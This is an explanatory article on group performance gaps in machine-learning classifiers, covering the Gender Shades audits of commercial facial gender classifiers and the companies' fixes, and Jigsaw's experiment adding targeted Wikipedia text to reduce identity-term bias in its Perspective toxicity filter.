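# Adding training data to close performance gaps between groups: facial gender classifiers and toxicity filters

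## How a classifier can work well on average and badly for one group

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, photographed faces into "male" or "female", or readers' comments into acceptable or rude. Most modern classifiers are built with machine learning, in which a program derives the sorting rules from examples. A classifier can be right nearly all the time and still make many more mistakes on one group of people than on another. The difference between its error rates on two groups of people, or on texts about two groups, is called a group performance gap.

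In the late 2010s, researchers documented large performance gaps between groups in two kinds of commercial classifier. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ sold gender classifiers, which label a face male or female, and these made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, ran a toxicity classifier, which scores comments for rudeness, and it gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Companies then added training data from or about the people their products served badly, and the measured gaps shrank.

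### From labelled examples to a decision

A classifier is trained on examples that already have the right answer attached, called a label. Jigsaw's researchers used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, each of which human raters had labeled toxic or non-toxic (Dixon, Li and colleagues, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017). "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to make people leave a discussion.

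During training, the program predicts the label for an example, compares its prediction with the actual label, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. It goes through the examples many times. The basic procedure doesn't take groups into account. It reduces the total error over all the examples, so a pattern that holds for 95% of them counts for far more than one that holds for the other 5%. The program also cannot distinguish mistaken labels from correct ones, so it learns to reproduce both.

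A trained classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the classifier treats the score as a positive result. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from the company's machine learning course, gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. Both go to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5, but only the first does if it is 0.95. A higher threshold sends fewer legitimate emails to the spam folder but lets more spam through.

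The choice of threshold also affects gaps between groups. Suppose harmless comments that mention gay people typically score 0.75 for toxicity, and other harmless comments score 0.2. A website that deletes everything above 0.7 will delete most of the first group and almost none of the second. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would prevent most of those wrongful deletions without any change to the model or its training data, but it would also let more abuse through.

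### Two kinds of error

Here is how an imaginary toxicity filter might do on 1,000 comments, 100 of them toxic:

| | Toxic comments | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the comment | 80 | 45 |
| Filter lets it through | 20 | 855 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

The 45 harmless comments that the filter flags are false positives. The false positive rate is their share of all harmless comments, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. The 20 toxic comments that the filter lets through are false negatives, and the false negative rate is their share of all toxic comments, which is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The overall error rate is 65 out of 1,000, or 6.5%. This is less impressive than it looks, because a filter that flagged nothing would have an error rate of 10%.

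To find a gap, a tester calculates the same error rates for each group separately. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) defines the gap in false positive rates between groups 0 and 1 as |FPR<sub>0</sub> − FPR<sub>1</sub>|, where FPR<sub>a</sub> is the false positive rate among harmless items from group *a*. It defines the gaps in false negative rates and overall error rates the same way. Suppose 50 of the 900 harmless comments in the table contain the word "gay", and 25 of the 45 false positives are among them. The false positive rate is then 50% for comments with the word and about 2.4% for the rest, a gap of nearly 48 percentage points, even though the filter's overall false positive rate is 5%.

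A gender classifier has no "harmful" label, so testers mostly report a plain error rate, the share of a group's faces that it labels incorrectly.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a gender classifier mislabels 1% of faces in a group of 900 people and 30% in a group of 100. It makes 9 mistakes on the large group and 30 on the small one, for an overall error rate of 3.9%. A company could truthfully advertise the classifier as 96% accurate, even though more than three quarters of its mistakes are on the small group, which makes up a tenth of the people.

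The average also depends on who is in the test. Developers usually compare systems on a benchmark, a shared, fixed set of labelled examples, which has whatever mix of people its makers happened to collect. The classifier just described would have an error rate of 15.5% if the badly served group made up half of the test, but only 2.3% if that group made up 4.4%.

The 4.4% figure comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which found that darker-skinned women made up that share of IJB-A, a face benchmark that the US government released in 2015 and meant to be geographically diverse. It also found that 86.2% of the people in Adience, a gender classification benchmark, had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of this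 test. The commercial classifiers were right on 87.9% to 93.7% of the faces overall, but mislabelled up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

Other high accuracy figures also came from unbalanced test sets. MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* (2018) mentions a US technology company whose researchers reported more than 97% accuracy for a face-recognition system. Their test set was more than 77% male and more than 83% white.

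Jigsaw ran into the same difficulty with text. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, its toxicity classifier did well on the company's test data, and the team had checked the raters' labels for accuracy, but users still found that it flagged harmless comments about particular groups. If the training data contains few of the sentences on which the model fails, a test set drawn from the same pool will contain few of them too. Dixon and colleagues therefore kept their ordinary test set to check overall quality and wrote a second one to check for bias, putting different identity terms (words that name a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "white") into the same sentences.

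### What the two products do

A gender classifier takes in a photograph of a face and returns "male" or "female". IBM, Microsoft and Face++ sold gender classifiers as part of larger face-analysis packages that other companies' programs could call over the internet. IBM's returned a confidence score along with the label. The other two returned only the label, so customers could not adjust the threshold. Buolamwini and Gebru found no documentation saying whether the label stood for biological sex or gender identity. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Performance of Automated Gender Classification Algorithms* (Ngan and Grother, 2015), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists possible uses: choosing which advertisement a digital sign shows to a passer-by, counting male and female shoppers, monitoring areas open to one gender only, and narrowing down searches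 of large photo databases. How much harm an error does depends very much on the use. Showing a woman an advertisement meant for men does her little harm. But in the report's example of a system that checks whether a person is female, a threshold strict enough to be right 99% of the time would wrongly turn away 10% of women.

Gender classification is easy to confuse with face recognition, and much of the press confused them. Gender classification assigns a gender label to one image, while face recognition decides whether two images show the same person (Pangelinan, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2023, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*). When *Gender Shades* came out, one headline read "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". NIST objected in 2019 that the best-known studies "did not evaluate face recognition algorithms", a line that the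 Security Industry Association, a trade group, quotes in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*.

Face recognition, a separate task from gender classification, also has gaps between groups. In its 2019 tests, NIST found that the false match rate, or how often software took two different people for the same person, often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The consequences differ too, since a false match in a police search can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. Part of the variation in false match rates comes from thresholds. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that operators often use one threshold for everybody, although different groups reach the same false match rate at different thresholds. Buolamwini has argued that developers use the same data-driven techniques for both tasks, which is a good reason to test both.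 But the error rate on one can't be inferred from the error rate on the other, and a repair that works for a gender classifier has to be tested on a face recognition system before anyone can say it works there.

Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective, scores short pieces of text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find them toxic. It launched in 2017 as a free service. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that The New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb built it into their comment systems, and that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Social scientists used it to measure incivility, and developers of language models used it to remove toxic text from their training data and to grade their models' output. The score does not measure how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it, and many users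 picked a threshold such as 0.7 with little justification. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

If a toxicity classifier misses an abusive comment, the person it targets has to read it. Dixon and colleagues point out that the effect of flagging a harmless comment depends on what the website does next. If comments containing "gay" score too high, a site that deletes high-scoring comments makes it harder to talk about being gay. A site where moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, would publish those comments sooner and delay everyone else's. If the moderators approve comments in batches, commenters may notice no difference.

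The face audits compared groups of people, while Jigsaw compared groups of texts because it usually had no information about who wrote a comment. Someone who uses the word "gay" may not be gay, so a smaller performance gap between identity terms does not necessarily mean a smaller gap between authors.

### Two ways for training data to go wrong

The suspected cause of the facial gender classifiers' errors on darker-skinned women was a shortage of training examples. A classifier trained on few darker-skinned women has few examples from which to learn what distinguishes them from darker-skinned men, and its mistakes on them add little to the total error that training reduces. Buolamwini and Gebru thought that skin colour might not be the whole explanation, since it may be correlated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were also rare in the training data. The shortage was inferred,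 because none of the three companies' documentation described their training data, and the skewed collections that the two researchers could inspect were public benchmarks.

Jigsaw could look for the cause in its training comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. About 9.6% of the comments in Dixon and colleagues' test sample were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005). The model lowered its error by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity. Google reports that the labels were correct and that the problem was a lack of harmless comments using words like this.

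Google also writes that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. But by the same calculation from the published Wikipedia figures, "gay" is the only one of the thirteen terms listed by Dixon and colleagues for which more than half the comments were toxic. About 19% of comments containing "muslim" were toxic, and about 12% of those containing "white". Perspective's full training set may have been more lopsided than the Wikipedia comments.

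These faults call for different additions to the training data. For faces, the obvious step is to collect more photographs of the people the data lacks, both women and men. For comments, the developer needs to add harmless sentences that contain the word "gay". Doubling the collection at random would add toxic uses of the word along with harmless ones and leave their proportion about the same.

Balanced data contain equal numbers from each group. Representative data, as the term is used here, contain enough of every group for the program to learn from, even if the numbers are unequal. (Statisticians often use "representative" for a sample that mirrors the population.) A collection of 400 faces, 100 from each of four groups, is balanced but probably far too small, while a collection of a million faces with 50,000 from the smallest group is badly unbalanced but may still be enough. Dixon and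 colleagues use "balancing" to mean bringing the share of toxic comments for each identity term into line with the share in the whole dataset, without trying to equalize the number of comments about each group.

When a company adds data and the gap shrinks, the added data may not be the reason, because companies seldom change one thing at a time. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab in 2018 that IBM's new model had half a million images "with balanced types" and a different underlying neural network. He added that the company had set out to address Buolamwini's questions directly, "including her benchmark". A better score on that benchmark could reflect the new images, the new network, a different threshold or attention to that particular test. An outsider who can only submit photographs and read the labels cannot separate these effects. Jigsaw was better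 able to measure the effect of added data, because it could train the same model with and without the extra sentences and compare the results.

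## The facial gender classifiers: an audit, the companies' fixes and a second audit

### The first audit

Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, began testing face-analysis products after trying four online demonstrations on a picture of herself. Two did not find a face in it, and the other two got her gender wrong. She writes on the project page for her study with Gebru that she wanted to know whether her features were unusual or whether a larger group of people would get similar results. She could not find this out from earlier research. NIST had found in 2015 that nine gender classifiers were 1.8 to 12.5 percentage points less accurate on women than on men, but it used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean.

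Buolamwini and Gebru used parliamentary portraits because governments post them online under permissive licences. They chose countries with many women in parliament: Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa, where most people have darker skin, and Iceland, Finland and Sweden, where most have lighter skin. The portraits are easy for a computer to classify because the politicians posed for them, usually with a neutral expression or a smile. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on less controlled pictures.

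Three people, including the two researchers, coded each face for gender and skin type, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to judge how vulnerable skin is to the sun. The scale runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest), and the researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and people in the same category can have very different skin. The coders judged gender by name, title and appearance, so "women" here means people the coders perceived as women.

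The published percentages work out to 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran all 1,270 photographs through the three products, with these error rates:

| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
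| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test but accounted for more than 60% of each product's mistakes. For women with the darkest skin (type VI), two of the products had error rates above 46%, according to MIT Media Lab, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Face++ classified more than 99% of darker-skinned men correctly, so dark skin alone doesn't seem to explain its errors on darker-skinned women. It labelled about 70% of darker faces "male", though only 54% belonged to men. This bias can come from a lack of darker-skinned women in the training data. It also means that Face++ could have removed some of the errors on women by moving the cut-off between "male" and "female", though this would have caused more errors on men.

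Photo quality was another possible explanation. All but about eight of the darker-skinned women sat in African parliaments, and the pictures from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting than the others. Buolamwini's team therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were consistent and included both skin groups. Microsoft's classifier made no mistakes on the men or the lighter-skinned women there, but it mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

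### What the companies did next

Buolamwini sent the results to the three companies in December 2017, before publishing them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) gives the date as 19 December, while Buolamwini and Gebru's project page gives 22 December. Security researchers who find a flaw in software similarly warn its maker privately and allow some time for a repair before they publish. The version of the paper sent to the companies did not name them, but the public version, released in February 2018, did.

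IBM released a new version 66 days after the disclosure, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Counting from 19 December 2017, the release dates were 23 February, 26 June and 27 June 2018.

In a reply that Buolamwini and Gebru excerpt on the project page, IBM said that it had been working on the new service for nine months and that the service "now uses different training data and different recognition capabilities". Ruchir Puri, the IBM architect who described the half a million balanced images and the new neural network, told MIT Media Lab that the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper". If the nine-month figure is right, IBM began at about the time of the first audit, well before it saw the results. IBM did not release its better-known collection of a million faces, Diversity in Faces, until 2019.

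Microsoft announced that it had expanded and revised its training and testing datasets, started collecting new data with particular attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. The company said error rates had fallen by a factor of up to 20 for people with darker skin and by a factor of nine for all women. Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher who works on blind spots in training data, called the fix mainly a technical challenge. She distinguished it from the harder problem of what to do when a system reproduces the biases of the society its data comes from.

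Buolamwini had heard nothing from Face++ by 6 February 2018, and Quartz could not get an immediate answer from the company either. Raji and Buolamwini later found no public explanation from Face++, but they searched only English-language company posts and American media, so they could have missed one in Chinese.

### The second audit

On 21 August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had not covered: Amazon, whose face-analysis product Rekognition had police customers, and Kairos, a small face recognition firm. The gap in this table is the highest error rate among the four groups minus the lowest, in percentage points.

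| | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 31.37 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies from the first audit narrowed their gaps, but IBM's remained much larger than the other two. Its program still mislabelled about one in six darker-skinned women. Face++, which had made no comment, cut its gap by the most percentage points. All three products still had their highest error rates on darker-skinned women.

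The companies made these gains while also reducing total error, which fell by 5.7 percentage points at Microsoft, 7.7 at IBM and 8.3 at Face++. Even before the fixes, the products had made hardly any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

The test included only 271 darker-skinned women, so chance has some effect on the percentages. If the women were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of faces. IBM's error rate would then be 34.7% ± 5.7 points in 2017 and 17.0% ± 4.5 points in 2018. These ranges are far apart, so chance can't explain the improvement. Microsoft's 1.52% comes from about four mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 4%, so a difference of a few faces is too small to justify ranking Microsoft above Face++.

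These margins are also too narrow, because the women were not a random sample. They were politicians, nearly all African, from a handful of countries, and the pictures were official portraits. The formula does not account for how the products would perform on teenagers, darker-skinned women from India or Brazil, or blurred pictures from a shop camera.

### Why IBM reported 3.46% and the auditors 16.97%

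IBM had published its own test of the new version, reporting an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The company called this "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy" in a statement quoted by Quartz, but the auditors found that the error rate had only halved.

The main difference was which answers each side counted. Raji and Buolamwini accepted whichever label IBM's program gave the higher confidence score, however low, because a customer who just reads off the answer does the same. IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99%.

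A program's error rate can be much lower if only its confident answers are counted. Suppose a program labels the faces of 100 women. It is confident about 60 of them and gets 2 of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 40 and gets 15 wrong. Its error rate is 3.3% (2 out of 60) if only the confident answers are counted, and 17% (17 out of 100) if all of them are.

IBM's counting method would be reasonable for a customer who discards low-confidence answers or passes them to a human. That customer would need to know how many answers fall below the cut-off, and for which groups. In the 2017 audit, Buolamwini and Gebru found that IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. If the new version behaved similarly, a 99% cut-off would have removed mostly the faces on which the program did badly. The groups' error rates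 would then look more alike, but darker-skinned women would get no usable answer much more often than anyone else.

The "tenfold" claim also compares the new version's confident answers with all of the old version's answers, so part of the apparent improvement comes from the change in counting. IBM had used its own set of photographs, modelled on the auditors' set, and this may account for some of the difference too.

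Amazon raised a similar objection when the second audit came out. In a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, the company's cloud computing arm, AWS, called the paper misleading and argued that accuracy has to be read together with the confidence of the prediction. Matt Wood, who ran AWS's artificial intelligence business, told the trade news site Biometric Update that the auditors had not used the latest version, and that Amazon had found no false matches in its own test on similar photographs at the recommended 99% confidence threshold. But false matches are errors of face recognition, so Wood's result does not answer a finding about gender classification. Not every customer followed the recommendation, either. Biometric Update quoted a spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, which used Amazon's product, as saying,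 "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

### Whether the new data closed the gaps

The companies encouraged people to attribute the classifiers' improvement to changes in the training data. Microsoft wrote that AI technologies "are only as good as the data used to train them", and IBM and Kairos published similar statements. This explanation is plausible, but the two audits cannot confirm it.

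Like IBM, Microsoft changed its training data and its classifier together. To separate the effects, a company would have to train the old network on the new images and the new network on the old images, then compare both with the versions it sold. No company published such a comparison. The companies also didn't publish the make-up of their training data before and after the updates, so outsiders don't know how many photographs of darker-skinned women they added. There is no public evidence that Face++, which improved the most, added any.

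A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much a large training set can help. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) trained their own gender classifier on 466,256 images from eight public collections. They corrected for unequal numbers of men and women but reported no correction for skin colour. On the parliamentary photographs, their classifier mislabelled 19.6% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men.

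The pattern is close to the one Buolamwini found in 2017, which supports the idea that ordinary face collections produce this kind of gap. But the 19.6% is also close, within the margin of error, to the 16.97% of IBM's new version, which had learned from about as many supposedly balanced images. The two programs differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that balancing alone helped IBM much. "Balanced types" may also have meant something other than equal numbers of darker-skinned women, since Puri did not define the phrase.

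The companies could also have tuned their products to the benchmark. Raji and Buolamwini write that nobody had shared it publicly or with any company between the two audits, but the first page of the 2018 paper offers it for download. Even without the download, anyone could assemble a near copy, as IBM did for its own test, because the portraits were on government websites and the paper named the parliaments. A model trained on such a copy, or repeatedly adjusted until it does well on one, may score higher on the benchmark than it would on unfamiliar faces. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this possibility.

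Tests on other photographs suggest that tuning to the parliamentary set does not fully explain the improvement. Qiu's team tried Microsoft's product on MORPH, a research collection of police mugshots, and it was right on 96.3% of the pictures of African-American women and 99.8% of those of white men. Its accuracy on the darker-skinned women in the parliamentary set was about the same, 95.9%. The team's own classifier was right on only 82.8% of the same African-American women, so the mugshots were not especially easy. But nobody had run Microsoft's 2017 version on these mugshots, so the size of the improvement on them is unknown. Amazon's results fit the suspicion of tuning a little better. Its product was right on 96.7% of the darker-skinned women in the parliamentary set but on only 92.9% of the African-American women in the mugshots. Qiu and colleagues warn that companies may in effect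 have trained on the parliamentary photographs by then.

A smaller problem is that the second audit calculated error rates without the photographs in which a program found no face, so a product that failed to detect darker-skinned women could have looked better than it was. Microsoft's error rate of 1.52% does not match any whole number of mistakes out of the 271 photographs of darker-skinned women, but it does match four mistakes out of 263 or 264. Its program therefore probably found no face in seven or eight photographs. Counting those as failures would raise its error rate to about 4%, still far below the 20.8% of 2017. The rates for IBM, Amazon and Kairos match 46, 85 and 61 mistakes out of the full 271, so leaving out photographs probably made no difference to them.

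Outsiders can no longer settle these questions by repeating the test. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has stopped providing the photographs because European privacy law now protects many of them, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It planned to release the companies' original 2017 responses instead. These could help researchers re-examine the first audit, but they don't cover the updates. IBM and Microsoft have since withdrawn the products.

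### Whether publicity caused the fixes

Raji and Buolamwini concluded that the first audit had pushed the three companies to prioritize the problem. They based this partly on a comparison with Amazon and Kairos, whose error rates on darker-skinned women in August 2018 were still similar to those of the other three companies a year earlier.

The comparison is suggestive, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so their error rates could have been falling, rising or steady. The auditors also did not pick the two companies at random. They included Amazon because of its sales to police, and Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos's chief executive had written an article on the subject, so the company knew about the problem. At most, then, the comparison is between companies that the auditors had named and companies that they had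 not. The results also do not clearly separate the two groups. IBM made 46 mistakes on darker-skinned women and Kairos made 61, a difference that could be chance if the two tests are treated as independent samples.

The dates are also mixed evidence that publicity prompted the fixes. IBM says it began work before it heard from Buolamwini, though the publicity may have affected what it worked on and how soon it released the result. The evidence is stronger for Microsoft, which released its update six months after the disclosure, referred to the recent concerns in its announcement, and linked to the audit's website.

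Amazon's later results are more informative, because its product was also measured before the company was named. The product mislabelled 31.37% of the darker-skinned women in August 2018, and Biometric Update reported that a retest a couple of months later found no improvement. Raji and Buolamwini published their results in January 2019. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that Buolamwini's side had not expected Amazon to be so far behind. When Qiu's team tested the product for their 2021 paper, it mislabelled 3.3% of darker-skinned women. Amazon said in January 2019 that a newer version already existed, so some of the improvement may have come before the publicity. Still, Amazon's gap, like those of IBM, Microsoft and Face++, shrank after auditors had named the company.

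In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, an American image-recognition firm that no published audit had covered. They ran the tests in October 2019 on 1,600 pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups. The gap in gender classification between the best-served and worst-served groups was 0.25 percentage points at Microsoft, 0.5 at Amazon and 19.1 at Clarifai. The photographs came from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection that developers also use for training, which may have made all three products look more accurate than they are. But Clarifai had the same access to the collection, and its gap was still similar to the gaps of 2017. Here too there is no earlier measurement to compare with, and Clarifai may simply have put less work into gender classification.

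Microsoft and Amazon also sold software that estimates a person's age, which the earlier audits had not tested. On the same celebrity pictures, the accuracy gap between their best-served and worst-served groups was about 29 percentage points at both companies, and darker-skinned women again got the least accurate results. Clarifai's gap was 11 points. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested. Age is harder to estimate than gender, and all three products were much less accurate at it, which left more room for a large gap. But if Microsoft and Amazon had improved their face data in a way that helped with every task, darker-skinned women should have benefited here too, and a 29-point gap gives little sign that they did.

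## The toxicity filter: Jigsaw's controlled experiment

### How users found the fault

When Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017, it was testing the service with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Jigsaw also ran a web page where anybody could type in a sentence and see its score. People could find a fault in Perspective by typing for a few minutes, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had to collect and label 1,270 portraits to find the fault in the gender classifiers.

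Complaints soon came from several sources. The AI Incident Database's *High-Toxicity Assessed on Text Involving Women and Minority Groups* dates the problem to 27 February 2017. It lists an article in Tablet magazine headlined "Google's New Hate Speech Algorithm Has a Problem With Jews" and one on the website Infowars alleging bias against conservatives.

The best-known complaint followed a Wired article that August, which used Perspective scores for 92 million comments to map online rudeness across the United States. Vermont ranked worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, typed sentences into the demonstration page to find out what counted as toxic. Sentences identifying the speaker as black or gay got high scores, as did some that mentioned a disability. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported a score of 87% for "I am a gay black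 woman", while "I am a man" scored lowest. A Jigsaw spokesperson told Engadget that Perspective was "still a work in progress" and that the company expected false positives.

West told Vermont Public's *Making Sense Of Data In The News* (2017) that people who talk about gay people are not necessarily fighting about them. She thought Vermonters might discuss social justice more than people in New Hampshire do. If so, Wired's map partly reflected what people talked about rather than how rudely they talked.

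*You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google*, a post on the blog of the language-data project ConceptNet, compares pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 9% for toxicity, and the same sentence with "Mexican" scored 29%. "Christianity is a major world religion" scored 37%, against 66% with "Islam". "Hello, my name is Emily" scored 4%, against 21% with "Shaniqua".

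The names may have had a different problem from the word "gay". The Perspective team later told the blogger that names such as "DeShawn" scored higher because they were missing from the model's vocabulary, while typical white American names were in it. Adding harmless sentences about gay people would not fix that. The blogger also wrote in April 2018 that Jigsaw had changed the demonstration page to show low scores as "not toxic", without fundamentally changing the model, so anyone who retyped the old sentences might have seen an improvement only because the display had changed.

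By September 2017 Jigsaw was also adding "more granular context" to its training sets, according to a person familiar with the company cited in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017). The same person said that phrases like "I am a gay black woman" scored high because the comments containing them often included swearing or insults.

### How much harmless text was missing

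The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments in Jigsaw's Wikipedia collection and 0.5% of all comments, which corresponds to roughly these counts:

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments containing "gay" | 368 | 271 | 639 |
| All comments | 12,271 | 115,549 | 127,820 |

Dixon and colleagues aimed to lower the toxic share of comments containing "gay" from about 58% to the overall level of about 9.6% by adding harmless text. The collection had 639 comments containing "gay", of which 368 were toxic. For those 368 to make up only 9.6%, the total would have to be about 3,830 (368 ÷ 0.096), so the collection was about 3,200 harmless comments short.

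This is a rough estimate because the published percentages are rounded. If the true figure behind "3%" were 2.5% or 3.5%, the shortage would be about 2,600 or 3,800. The same calculation for the other twelve terms on the researchers' published list adds about 1,700 examples, mostly for "homosexual" and "queer". The total is about 4,900, close to the 4,620 passages the researchers added. They did not publish a breakdown by term.

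The estimate also doesn't account for comment length, which mattered because toxic comments tend to be short and the researchers' model was sensitive to length. If they had added only long passages, the model could have learned that "gay" is harmless in a long text and still flagged "I am a gay man". They therefore sorted comments into length ranges and corrected the balance for each term within each range.

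### Where the added text came from

The researchers took the added passages from Wikipedia articles rather than from new comments, and presumed that they were harmless. Harmless comments with these words were rare, and paying people to read enough new comments to find them could have been prohibitively expensive. As a check, the researchers had 1,000 examples labelled, and 99.5% were harmless. At that rate, about 23 of the 4,620 added passages would have had the wrong label.

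The additions made the training set only 3.6% larger, but they greatly changed the proportions for particular words because those words had been rare.

### Three versions of the same model

Dixon and colleagues compared three training sets:

- The baseline was the original 127,820 comments.
- The random control was the same comments plus 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles.
- The targeted set was the same comments plus 4,620 Wikipedia passages chosen to correct the balance for particular terms and lengths.

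The researchers used the same type of neural network each time. Training involves some randomness, so two models can differ even when trained on identical data. The researchers trained ten models on each set to see how much the results varied by chance.

Jigsaw's researchers tested the thirty models on ordinary Wikipedia comments and on about 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into templates. Harmless templates included "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and toxic ones included "I hate all ___". For each term, half of the sentences were toxic. Since "gay" and "Canadian" went into the same templates, a higher error rate for "gay" had to come from how the model treated the word.

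### Measuring the gaps between terms

There were 51 identity terms, so the researchers needed a way to combine many gaps into one number. For false positives they used this formula:

False positive equality difference = Σ<sub>t∈T</sub> |FPR − FPR<sub>t</sub>|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the harmless template sentences, FPR<sub>t</sub> is the rate on those containing the term *t*, and *T* is the list of terms. The formula adds up the absolute differences between each term's rate and the overall rate. For example, if three terms have false positive rates of 10%, 10% and 40%, and the overall rate is 20%, the differences are 10, 10 and 20 percentage points, so the sum is 40 points, or 0.4. A model with the same rate for every term would score 0. The formula for false negatives works the same way.

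The researchers used AUC ("area under the curve") to check that the fix had not made the model worse overall. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUC does not depend on the threshold for labeling a comment toxic.

| | Baseline | Random control | Targeted text |
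|---|---|---|---|
| False positive equality difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Average distance per term, percentage points | 14.5 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| False negative equality difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Average distance per term, percentage points | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The averages in the table are not in the paper, and they assume that the published sums cover all ten models. Two error rates can differ by at most 1, so the sum for one model over 51 terms cannot exceed 51, but the published figure is 74.13. It therefore appears to be a sum of 510 distances across the ten models, which gives an average of 74.13 ÷ 510, or 0.145. *Conversation AI's Pinned AUC Unintended Model Bias Demo* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018), a notebook of code for a similar analysis, also groups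 repeated trainings of one model together, which fits this reading.

The targeted text reduced the false positive sum by 29%, while the random text raised it slightly. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

Adding only harmless examples could have taught the model to let through anything containing the word "gay", including abuse. The sum for false negatives fell by 16%, so the fix did not make the model miss much more abuse about some groups than about others. However, the sum only measures differences between terms, so it would stay the same if the model missed more abuse about every group equally. The AUC on template sentences rose from 0.952 to 0.960, which is some reassurance, because simply lowering every score would have left it unchanged.

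The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each model, at the point where its false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal, so some of the change in error rates could have come from the thresholds. But the three training sets ranked in the same order on a third measure, which needs no threshold.

### Why this is better evidence than the face audits

Jigsaw's researchers kept the type of network and the original comments the same, so the added text is the only planned difference between the baseline and the other two sets. IBM and Microsoft, by contrast, had changed their training data and their classifiers at the same time.

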